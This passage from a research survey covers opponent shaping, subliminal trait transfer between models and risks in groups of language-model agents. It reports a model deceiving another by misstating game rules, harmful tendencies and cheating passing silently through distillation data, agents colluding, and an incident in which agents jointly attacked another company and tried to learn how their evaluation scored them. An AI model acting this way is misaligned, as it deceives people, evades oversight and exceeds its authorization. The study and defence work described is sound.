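Suppose B is 100, and an action lowers the shaper's reward by 1 now but raises its later reward by 0.05 in every game. The total effect is −1 + 100 × 0.05 = 4, so the action is worth taking, and the formula gives it a credit of −0.01 + 0.05 = 0.04. A method that counts only one game gives it −1 + 0.05 = −0.95, which counts against the action. Meulemans and colleagues found that earlier methods gave the current game too much weight in this way and lost the signal needed for shaping.

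Their agents learned to cooperate in several social dilemmas, games where each player's individual incentives lead to a bad result for everybody. But the same method produced something close to Press and Dyson's extortion against ordinary learners. The learning rule is not biased towards either outcome. An agent may gain most by cooperating when it meets another shaper, but by exploiting its opponent when it meets an ordinary learner.

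### Language models trained against each other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied this approach to language models. They had two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, play each other. Each copy received a description of the game and both players' last moves, and replied with a single token for its action. The shaper also received a running count of earlier outcomes. The ordinary learner updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after every five episodes, and learned from its total reward over those five.

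| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, a player who goes straight beats one who swerves, but both do terribly if neither swerves. In each of the first three games in the table, the shaper won nearly as much as it could.

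The prisoner's dilemma result is more extreme than extortion, because Press and Dyson's victim still does better than under mutual defection, while this opponent earned 0.10 when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at the start of training, then gradually stopped while its opponent went on cooperating. Presumably the opponent had almost stopped trying defection by then, much as the pricing algorithms got stuck because they no longer tried lower prices.

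The last two rows show the same method helping both sides. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets much less than from hunting a hare. Ordinary learners settled for hares in 90 percent of runs, but with a shaper they always ended up hunting stags. For the last row, the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation, and the shaper led its opponent to cooperate. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected at equilibrium.

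These were tiny models playing games with two actions. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used somewhat larger models, some of which could talk to each other. They first asked whether language models need special training to cooperate, since the models have already learned human norms from text and earlier fine-tuning.

Researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, each playing against itself, in three games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and they relabelled its actions A and B so that the models wouldn't recognize it. All the models started with higher payoffs than mutual defection would give, then gradually fell to that level. In a game about dividing items, they learned to claim as much as possible of everything, including items that were worth more to the other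 player.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, includes conversation. Each round, both players receive a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. They earn the most together if both tell the truth and the coins go to the player with the winning hand. Ordinary training taught the models to report their hands honestly and then demand all the coins anyway.

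To change this, Piche and colleagues adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. LOLA's cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment changes only the weight that training gives to each action. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turned out for an agent than that agent's usual result. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action at time t in proportion to A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

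A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ (summed over earlier times k < t)

The sum measures how well agent 1 has been doing lately, and β sets how strongly the sum affects the weight. Suppose a greedy action helps agent 1 by 0.5 and hurts agent 2 by 1, and βγ equals 1. If agent 1 has been doing well, with a sum of 2, the weight is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and training discourages the action. If agent 1 has been doing badly, with a sum of −2, the weight is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and training encourages it. The resulting behavior resembles tit-for-tat, although nobody programmed that strategy in.

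In an experiment with three training runs per game, removing the extra term reduced the average reward from 2.96 to 1.0 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 111 to 83 in the division game and from 41 to 29 in Trust-and-Split. The next table compares the agents in Trust-and-Split over eight runs. The greedy agents were trained in the ordinary way, and the cooperators were trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

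| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents that always cooperate do best when paired with each other and worst when paired with greedy agents. Partners of an Advantage Alignment agent earned more by cooperating (37.1) than by being greedy (30.0). When Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new model to earn as much as possible against it, the new model learned to cooperate. But the Advantage Alignment agent also took more than its share from agents that always cooperate.

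They ran the same test on GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One of the Qwen model's tricks was to misstate the rules, for instance by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Because GPT-OSS-120B's parameters were frozen, this was not opponent shaping. One ordinary learner with an incentive to deceive was enough to exploit the larger model. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

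Advantage Alignment is not yet a reliable remedy. Two of its eight runs still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, that model's output became malformed in all three runs. The training also needs the other agent's advantages, so whoever runs it must see both agents' rewards, which two companies whose agents bargain with each other are unlikely to share. Prompting is simpler, but instructions to play something like tit-for-tat worked only in the prisoner's dilemma.

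### Paying the learner instead

An agent can also openly pay another agent to change its actions. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies contracts in which a principal, such as an insurer, promises a learning agent a payment τ(a) for each action a. The agent receives its usual reward plus τ(a), and the principal's reward falls by the same amount. The principal doesn't initially know the agent's rewards, so it first estimates how large a payment it takes to change the agent's choice. It then uses these estimates to set payments that steer the agent towards the actions with the highest combined reward. Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best possible combined reward shrinks to zero if the agent explores enough and doesn't accumulate too much regret.

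In the two-by-two game, the row player could play Top and pay the column player 1.1 whenever it chooses Right. The column player would then earn 1.1 instead of 1, and the row player would keep 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, so both would do better than at the equilibrium. But the row player could earn 2.49 by shaping, without paying anything. A contract gives the row player a reason to leave the equilibrium of Top against Left, but no reason to prefer the contract to manipulation unless someone else requires a contract or shaping is too slow.

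While the row player is still working out how much to offer, the column player could also take advantage by refusing 1.1 and choosing Left until the offer reached 1.9. The row player would then keep only 1.1, which is still more than 1. Helou's condition on regret rules out an agent that holds out like this for long, because every refused offer adds to its regret. Helou notes from earlier work that without some such assumption about how the agent responds, the principal's losses grow in proportion to time.

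## A model trained on another model's output

Shaping and contracts both work through the rewards a learner receives. A language model can also change another model through the text it writes, if a developer trains the other model on that text. The model that writes the text need not gain anything from this.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate the output of a teacher model. The student learns either from the teacher's finished text or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The usual aim is a model that is cheaper to run but almost as capable. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026), distillation often works better when the student's starting parameters come from the teacher.

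Developers can have a model write as much text as they want on any subject, which is hard to do with human writers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models now write training data, filter the text that other models learn from, label which answers are better and judge other models' output.

### Owls in number sequences

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits from its teacher that are unrelated to the training text, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and trained another copy of GPT-4.1, which had not been given the owl instruction, on the numbers.

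Students trained on numbers their teacher generated named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time. Training on numbers alone therefore doesn't produce the preference.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* adds that even examples the researchers had checked by hand passed on the trait.

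Harmful tendencies spread the same way. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations from the output of a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers. A student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers. When a user complained about her husband, the student recommended murdering him in his sleep, as Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports.

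Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Alibaba's Qwen, a model built on a different base. This control suggests that the numbers don't contain a coded message about owls, since Qwen should have been able to learn from a message that any capable reader could decode.

### Why imitation can transfer a trait

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose both models start with the parameters θ₀, and training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + d, where d is a small change that gives it the trait. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in the parameters into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs have then changed by Jd. If the student's parameters change by δ, its outputs change by Jδ, so imitating the teacher means reducing the error

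½ ‖Jδ − Jd‖²

The student starts at δ = 0, where the gradient of this error is −JᵀJd. A training step of size η goes against the gradient and changes the student's parameters by

δ = η JᵀJd

The inner product of this step with d shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

dᵀδ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the first step can't move the student against the teacher's direction. It moves the student some way in that direction unless Jd is zero, which would mean that the teacher's training left its number outputs unchanged. The calculation doesn't depend on what the outputs mean.

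Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step that reduced some error L, such as its error on questions about animals when "owl" counts as the correct answer. Then d points in a direction that lowers L, and a small enough student step in a similar direction also lowers L, even though the student's data contain no questions about animals.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls equals w₁, and the number it writes equals w₁ + w₂. Training raises the teacher's w₁ to 1, so the teacher writes 1. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and is trained only on this number. Both parameters affect its output equally, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student now writes the same number as the teacher and has half the teacher's preference for owls.

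### Where the proof stops

As Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Through Noise*, Cloud and colleagues' theorem has the same two conditions, a shared starting point and a single small step. If the starting points differ, the student's preference can move in the opposite direction. For example, if the number in the student's model equals w₂ − w₁, the student imitates the teacher's 1 by raising w₂ and lowering w₁, so its preference for owls falls.

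Large steps are a problem because J changes with the parameters. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar guarantee for the student's outputs after one step, and note that the exact symmetry behind it breaks down over many steps.

The result also applies to d as a whole. If the teacher learned several things at once, the student can move in the teacher's direction overall while moving the opposite way on one trait. The calculation also doesn't directly cover the teacher that was instructed to love owls, because an instruction doesn't change the parameters.

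Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over many steps, using a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student from the same starting point to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student was not trained on any images of digits, but it recognized 55 percent of them on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

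The student's training steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78 percent of the time, but only slightly. The average cosine of the angle between the training gradient and the digit-recognition gradient was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This slight alignment, repeated over many steps, was enough to transfer the skill. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

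A shared starting point isn't strictly necessary either. In a similar experiment, Brockers and colleagues gave the student the teacher's output layers but randomized all its hidden layers. With enough extra outputs, the student still learned to recognize digits better than chance. When they randomized the layer that produces the digit answers, accuracy stayed at chance. These results come from tiny networks, but they make it risky to assume that two models are safe from each other just because they started differently.

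### Which conditions matter

Results with open language models have been much less consistent than those with GPT-4.1. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found clear transfer from prompted teachers in only one of the four models they tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) called the effect fragile. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to fine-tune a model that takes relatively little compute. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

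Feng and colleagues traced the first of these findings to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, while a student with all its parameters trained did so 3 percent of the time. Each figure is for the learning rate that gave that student the strongest transfer. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly.

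Their explanation is that a model with many free parameters can memorize a small dataset, whereas a constrained model has to find a simple pattern that accounts for all the data, and the teacher's preference is simple. Adding data has a similar effect to constraining the model, because each new example makes memorizing harder. For high-rank students, repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times had much less effect than adding new examples.

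The student's answers also depend on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves, and the system prompt in every training example described the model as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 98 percent of its answers with the same system prompt, 13 percent with no system prompt, and 1 percent with Qwen's usual one.

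### Competing explanations

One early proposed explanation was token entanglement. A language model has far more tokens than internal dimensions, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated numbers. The teacher writes those numbers more often, and a student that learns to write them becomes more likely to say "owl". But transfer persists when researchers exclude the entangled tokens. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that entanglement contributes to transfer in the number experiments but is not the main cause.

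Schrodi and colleagues instead point to divergence tokens, the places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Brockers and colleagues report that these make up about 5 percent of tokens and carry most of the signal. This shows where the signal is but doesn't explain how training on numbers changes a model's preference for animals.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a particular direction. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the student's training numbers, almost none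 of the preference reached the student. For four of the 16 animals they tested, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector directly to the model never produced the preference, and students didn't learn it from the teacher's numbers either.

This helps close the gap in the calculation, because adding a fixed vector has the same effect as adding constants to the network. That is a kind of parameter change, so a prompted teacher behaves roughly as if it had a nonzero d. The fixed-vector explanation is also consistent with the failure when the base models differ, because different models represent the same concept by different vectors, and one model's vectors generally did little to help predict another model's numbers.

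Steering vectors probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on text from teachers with more complicated traits.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | 90,000 number sequences | 23.5% in French | 0.0% with male names |
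| Cheats at computer chess | 100,000 number sequences | Tries to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

In the letter-counting test, the best steering vector found raised accuracy only to 48.8 percent. The steered model gave no correct answers for counts larger than those in the teacher's training, while the student got 11.1 percent of these right.

Transfer was always partial and sometimes depended on the form of the data. One teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38 percent of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. A student trained on the text alone explained none of it. Text records only the tokens the teacher sampled, so it is a much noisier signal than the full probabilities. Noise may also be why demonstrations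 usually need tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes.

### What inspection misses

A developer who reads every number in the owl dataset will find nothing false or offensive. The teacher did the task correctly, unlike a Byzantine participant that sends a forged gradient. Checking the intentions of the people who train the student doesn't help either, because they may be careful and honest and still pass on a trait that neither they nor the teacher's developers know about. Cloud and colleagues therefore suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their data come from, as well as how the models behave.

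Testing the student's behaviour can also give false reassurance. An evaluator who used Qwen's usual system prompt would have missed the preference for wolves, and one who tried only male names would not have seen the student switch to French. An auditor cannot certify a dataset without knowing how developers will train on it, since the same 25,800 sequences had almost no effect under one training method and a strong effect under another.

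Filters sometimes fail simply because they miss evidence in the text. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. A second model, told what to look for, removed suspicious answers. Students trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when their base model differed from the teacher's. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found faint traces of the preference in those answers, and that people could often spot the traces by reading. A better filter might help in this case, but not when the data contain no such traces.

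### Defences

The simplest precaution is to choose a student with a different base model, but this gives up the advantages of a shared starting point, and Feng and colleagues still found weak transfer between different base models. Developers can also leave divergence tokens out of the training, which eliminated the effect in Schrodi and colleagues' experiments, or use inoculation prompting, which adds the instruction that produced the trait to the student's training examples. These last two methods require developers to know which trait they are trying to stop.

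The evidence is mixed on whether keeping the student close to its original behaviour generally reduces transfer. Liminal training, which applies this constraint most strongly early on and then relaxes it, reduced transfer in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment accuracy fell only from 55 to 49 percent. Several standard constraints made transfer stronger in Feng and colleagues' experiments. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the student's movement only along the direction associated with the trait, which again requires identifying that direction first.

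Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to find the trait without knowing what it is. They have one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, and train a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait should change every copy in much the same way, while the skills the copies learn should vary with the task. Let Δ̄ be the average parameter change and S the matrix that measures how the changes vary between copies. The estimated trait direction is

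û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the copies differ more. Suppose four copies move by 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait direction and by 2, 4, 8 and 10 along a perpendicular skill direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it points mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.01 and 10. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.6 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely along the trait direction.

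Developers can then exaggerate this direction to see what the model starts talking about, and remove it if they find an unwanted trait. The method recovered animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. But it always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, and it can fail if the trait helps with the tasks or affects the copies unevenly. Egan and colleagues consider an unevenly transferred trait less dangerous, because a student is less likely to show it reliably. This argument is weaker for backdoors, which can do harm even if they appear only occasionally.

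### Losing variety over generations

When developers train one model on another's output, then train a third on the second's, and so on, the models' output can gradually lose quality and variety. Researchers call this model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes it from subliminal learning, which takes only one round of training and need not make the student less capable.

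Rare material is especially likely to be lost. Suppose a phrase appears in one sentence in 1,000, and each new model learns only from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The first sample has a 37 percent chance of not containing the phrase. If it doesn't, and each model reproduces the frequencies in its sample, no later model will produce the phrase.

Keeping the original text prevents this kind of permanent loss. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that adding model-written data to the original data, instead of replacing it, avoids collapse, not just delays it. *Position* (2025) reports that a model's error grows without limit when each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, but not when the data accumulates, even though the original text becomes an ever smaller share of the total.

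*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the gloomier conclusion that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the model-written share shrinks towards zero. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. This paper compares training on mixed data with training on the same amount of real data, and a model can do worse in this comparison even if its error stays bounded.

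## Language-model agents that read each other's messages

A student model picks up its teacher's traits when a developer trains it on the teacher's output. A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools or messages over many steps. It can also change its behaviour during a task because of something it reads, even though no training changes its parameters.

This is possible because a language model's next action depends on its context, the text it takes as input. The context includes its instructions, a record of what it has done so far and any messages from other agents. If c is the context, the agent takes action a with probability π(a | c). When a message m arrives, this probability becomes π(a | c, m). The function π is the same, but its input has changed, so the agent may act differently.

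A Q-learner usually adjusts its estimates gradually, whereas one message can reverse a language-model agent's whole plan. The agent loses what it learned from messages when somebody clears its context. But if it has saved what it learned in a shared file, other agents can read the file and learn the same thing after the first one has stopped running.

In a group, each agent's output becomes part of the evidence the others act on. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that safety research should directly study how agents respond to each other's output, because agents that behave well alone can still spread a false belief through a whole population.

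Suppose four agents have to find out whether a database is safe to delete. The first checks and reports that it is. The second and third read the report and repeat it without checking, so the fourth agent has three messages that agree. Assume the database was as likely to be safe as not beforehand, and that a check is right 80 percent of the time. Three independent checks that agreed would make the odds that it is safe 4³ = 64 to 1, but only one agent has checked, so the odds are 4 to 1. No agent has lied, and the fourth can't tell from the messages alone how many agents checked.

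### How a population settles on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested what happens when many agents learn from one another in this way. It used the naming game, a standard model of how people come to share a word for something. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's context starts empty and holds the choices and scores from its last five interactions.

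The prompt told each agent to maximize its own points, given how the other player behaved. It didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population, and nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair. Most experiments had 24 agents and ten letters. The agents in each population were all copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama.

Agents that choose at random from ten letters match only one time in ten, so most early interactions failed. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, then one became more common, and soon every agent used it. Three of the four models reached this point by the fifteenth round, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did populations that could choose from all 26.

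In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents that matched in their first interaction chose the same letter again 99.4 percent of the time, and those that did not match switched 97.3 percent of the time. Once everyone uses the same letter, an agent that changes alone loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, so the convention is a Nash equilibrium.

### A preference that single agents do not show

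With the full alphabet, populations always settled on A, even though any letter would have served equally well. Single agents already preferred A before they had any history, so testing one agent would have made this result predictable.

With ten letters that did not include A, single copies of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference, but populations of each model still settled on some letters much more often than on others. Ashery and colleagues used the two-letter game to trace the origin of this collective bias. In 10,000 trials with an empty history, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time, not significantly different from half. Its choices were still balanced on average after one interaction, but not after two.

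| First two interactions | Then chooses M | Then chooses Q, if the letters are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with M, then fails with Q | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Fails with Q, then succeeds with M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Succeeds with Q, then fails with Q | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Succeeds with M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns. The difference is largest in the first row, where an agent that has failed with M and then with Q usually goes back to M, but one that has failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q less than half the time.

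Averaged over these eight histories, the agent chooses M 56.3 percent of the time. If two of these agents meet, they match on M with probability 0.563² = 0.32 and on Q with probability 0.437² = 0.19, so successes with M are about 1.7 times as common as successes with Q. Because agents repeat what has succeeded, the small preference for M grows with each interaction until the whole population uses M.

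The statistical test could have missed a preference of about one percentage point in the first interaction, so the single agents may not have been perfectly neutral. But the differences in the first and third rows are far larger, and they appear only in agents with a history.

A standard test of one agent with an empty history therefore misses the bias. An evaluator could give artificial histories to a single agent, which is essentially how the table was made. With two letters and five remembered interactions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories, but with ten letters there are 100⁵, or ten billion, because each interaction has 100 possible results. The evaluator would also have to know which histories occur often, and this depends on what the other agents do.

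### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then tried to break an established convention. They gave every agent a history in which everyone had used the same letter, and added some committed agents that always used the other one. The rest of the population switched to the committed agents' letter if there were enough of them, and otherwise the two letters coexisted.

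The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on the letter and the model. Conventions on the letter that populations tended to choose anyway were harder to overturn. When committed agents were needed, the share required ranged from 2 percent of the population with Llama 3 (one agent out of 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less popular letter even without committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent.

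A committed agent is a much weaker adversary than a traitor in the Byzantine generals problem, because it tells everyone the same thing. A protocol for the generals' problem could protect 48 machines even against 15 traitors. The agents in the naming game have no such protocol. They reach agreement by switching names after a failure, which also allows a committed minority to change the name they agree on.

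These were older models choosing meaningless letters, and they were paired at random, whereas in a real network some agents would talk to each other far more often than others. Ashery and colleagues found that the results held when they varied the prompt and the labels, but they suggest testing conventions that matter more, such as norms about gender or race. The experiment shows that a group can have a bias its members lack when tested alone, but not how often this happens in practice.

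### Teams as distributed systems

Agents that work on a project together have to divide the work as well as agree. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, propose designing such teams with the help of distributed computing, because the two kinds of system have four properties in common:

- Independence: each agent or machine has only its own local information.
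- Communication: they coordinate by sending messages.
- Concurrency: they work at the same time, so one may act on information that another has already changed.
- Fallibility: any of them can stall or produce a wrong result.

To test the comparison, Mieczkowski and colleagues gave programming projects to teams of one to five agents. All the agents in a team were copies of the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each project had 20 subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each depended on the one before. In the most serial version, 16 depended on one another.

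Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computers, limits how much faster a team can be than a single worker. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, the speed-up with n workers is at most

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

The researchers set p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three versions. Five agents can therefore work at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one. Even an unlimited number of agents could only double the speed of the mixed version, because half of its work has to happen in sequence.

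When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the teams followed this pattern, gaining most on parallel projects and almost nothing on serial ones. On parallel projects, the typical speed-up was about 2.2, below the theoretical limit, although teams made up only of Claude agents did not fall significantly short of it. On serial projects, teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but worked only 1.13 times as fast.

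In a second experiment, the agents had to choose their own subtasks and coordinate by message. The table gives the medians for both arrangements.

| | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent, in seconds | 2.64 | 1.42 |

The typical team that chose its own work was slower than one agent alone. Two agents would edit the same file at once, and one version overwrote the other without warning. Agents also rewrote files that a teammate had already finished, or began a subtask before anyone had completed the work it depended on. Each agent was acting on information about the project that its teammates had made out of date, just as the drivers relied on outdated records of an empty road.

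Coordination also took time. Five agents that all talk to one another form 10 pairs that must be kept up to date, and 20 agents form 190. Teams that chose their own work sent more messages and had more rounds in which they finished nothing. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work that a slow one had not started.

The comparison between the two arrangements favours assignment in advance, because the researchers knew how the subtasks depended on one another. In most real projects, somebody has to discover these dependencies along the way, and an agent acting as leader could get them wrong. The study also measured speed and coordination but left for later work how a team should tolerate members that give false or misleading answers, which is the most important part of distributed computing for safety.

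### When the errors are matters of meaning

Methods for tolerating faults don't transfer directly to language-model agents, because these agents write to each other in ordinary language. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) list three assumptions of classical coordination theories that fail here. The theories usually assume that a machine gives the same output for the same input, but a language model samples its answer and may give a different one each time. They also assume that messages have a fixed format, which English sentences don't have, and that a message is either right or wrong, although the meaning of a sentence can shift slightly each time an agent passes it on.

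Suppose a research agent reports that a repair would cost "about 40,000". A second agent summarizes this as a budget of 40,000, and a third writes that 40,000 is available. A purchasing agent then spends the money, although nobody approved the spending. No single change is an obvious mistake. If each hand-off preserves the meaning 95 percent of the time, the meaning is still intact after ten hand-offs only about 60 percent of the time.

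Standard safeguards would not catch this. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but every message in this chain is authentic. Locking a file prevents two agents from editing it at once, but doesn't help if one agent writes distances in miles and another reads them as kilometres. A majority vote requires a program to match answers that mean the same thing, and "remove the old records" may or may not mean the same as "archive the old records". The program can ask another language model to decide, but that model can misread the answers too.

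Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that the comparison is still useful, because researchers learn where they need new theory when a team departs from what distributed computing predicts. This seems reasonable for questions of speed and workload, where the predictions held fairly well. Their argument is less reassuring for guarantees of correctness, since a proof that depends on recognizing identical messages doesn't apply to messages that only roughly agree.

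Misunderstandings appear to be common. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite work by Cemri and colleagues, who examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and attributed 79 percent of the failures to unclear specifications and poor coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying model.

### Failures that appear only in groups

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful group behaviour in 15 constructed scenarios. In one, agents competed for a cheap tier of computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Two agents could give each other priority and delay the rest, although nobody had told them to work together. In another, agents discussed a question in front of a moderator who began by disagreeing with the majority. The majority view still prevailed over repeated rounds, even against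 agents with more expertise.

Some failures did not involve selfishness. When Huang and colleagues gave one agent a mark of authority, the agents after it followed its view and dropped plans that had met the required standards. Agents also performed worse with partly ambiguous instructions than with very clear or very vague ones. They could follow clear instructions and had room to adapt when instructions were vague, but when instructions were partly ambiguous, their attempts to adapt conflicted with their roles.

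Huang and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these failures by themselves. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often had little effect when the scenario still rewarded such behavior. In the pricing experiment, by contrast, an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices almost down to cost. Pierucci and colleagues cite another case in which prohibitions in the prompt failed when agents had incentives to break them, while rules enforced from outside reduced collusion. Written instructions seem to work only in some settings. Because a warning is a fairly weak safeguard, its failure doesn't show that better training of the individual agents would fail.

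*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 that was not part of a planned study of group behaviour. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during an evaluation came into contact. Of the 533 active in the main phase, over 90 percent joined an unauthorized attack on another company, and some agents accepted failure at their own task to help the group. Most agents' recorded reasoning included the aim of learning how the evaluation scored them. Some also included the aim of helping their peers, or the argument that their task was impossible and others were already taking part. The investigators, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and these agents made errors. A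 researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover whether this explains their behaviour.

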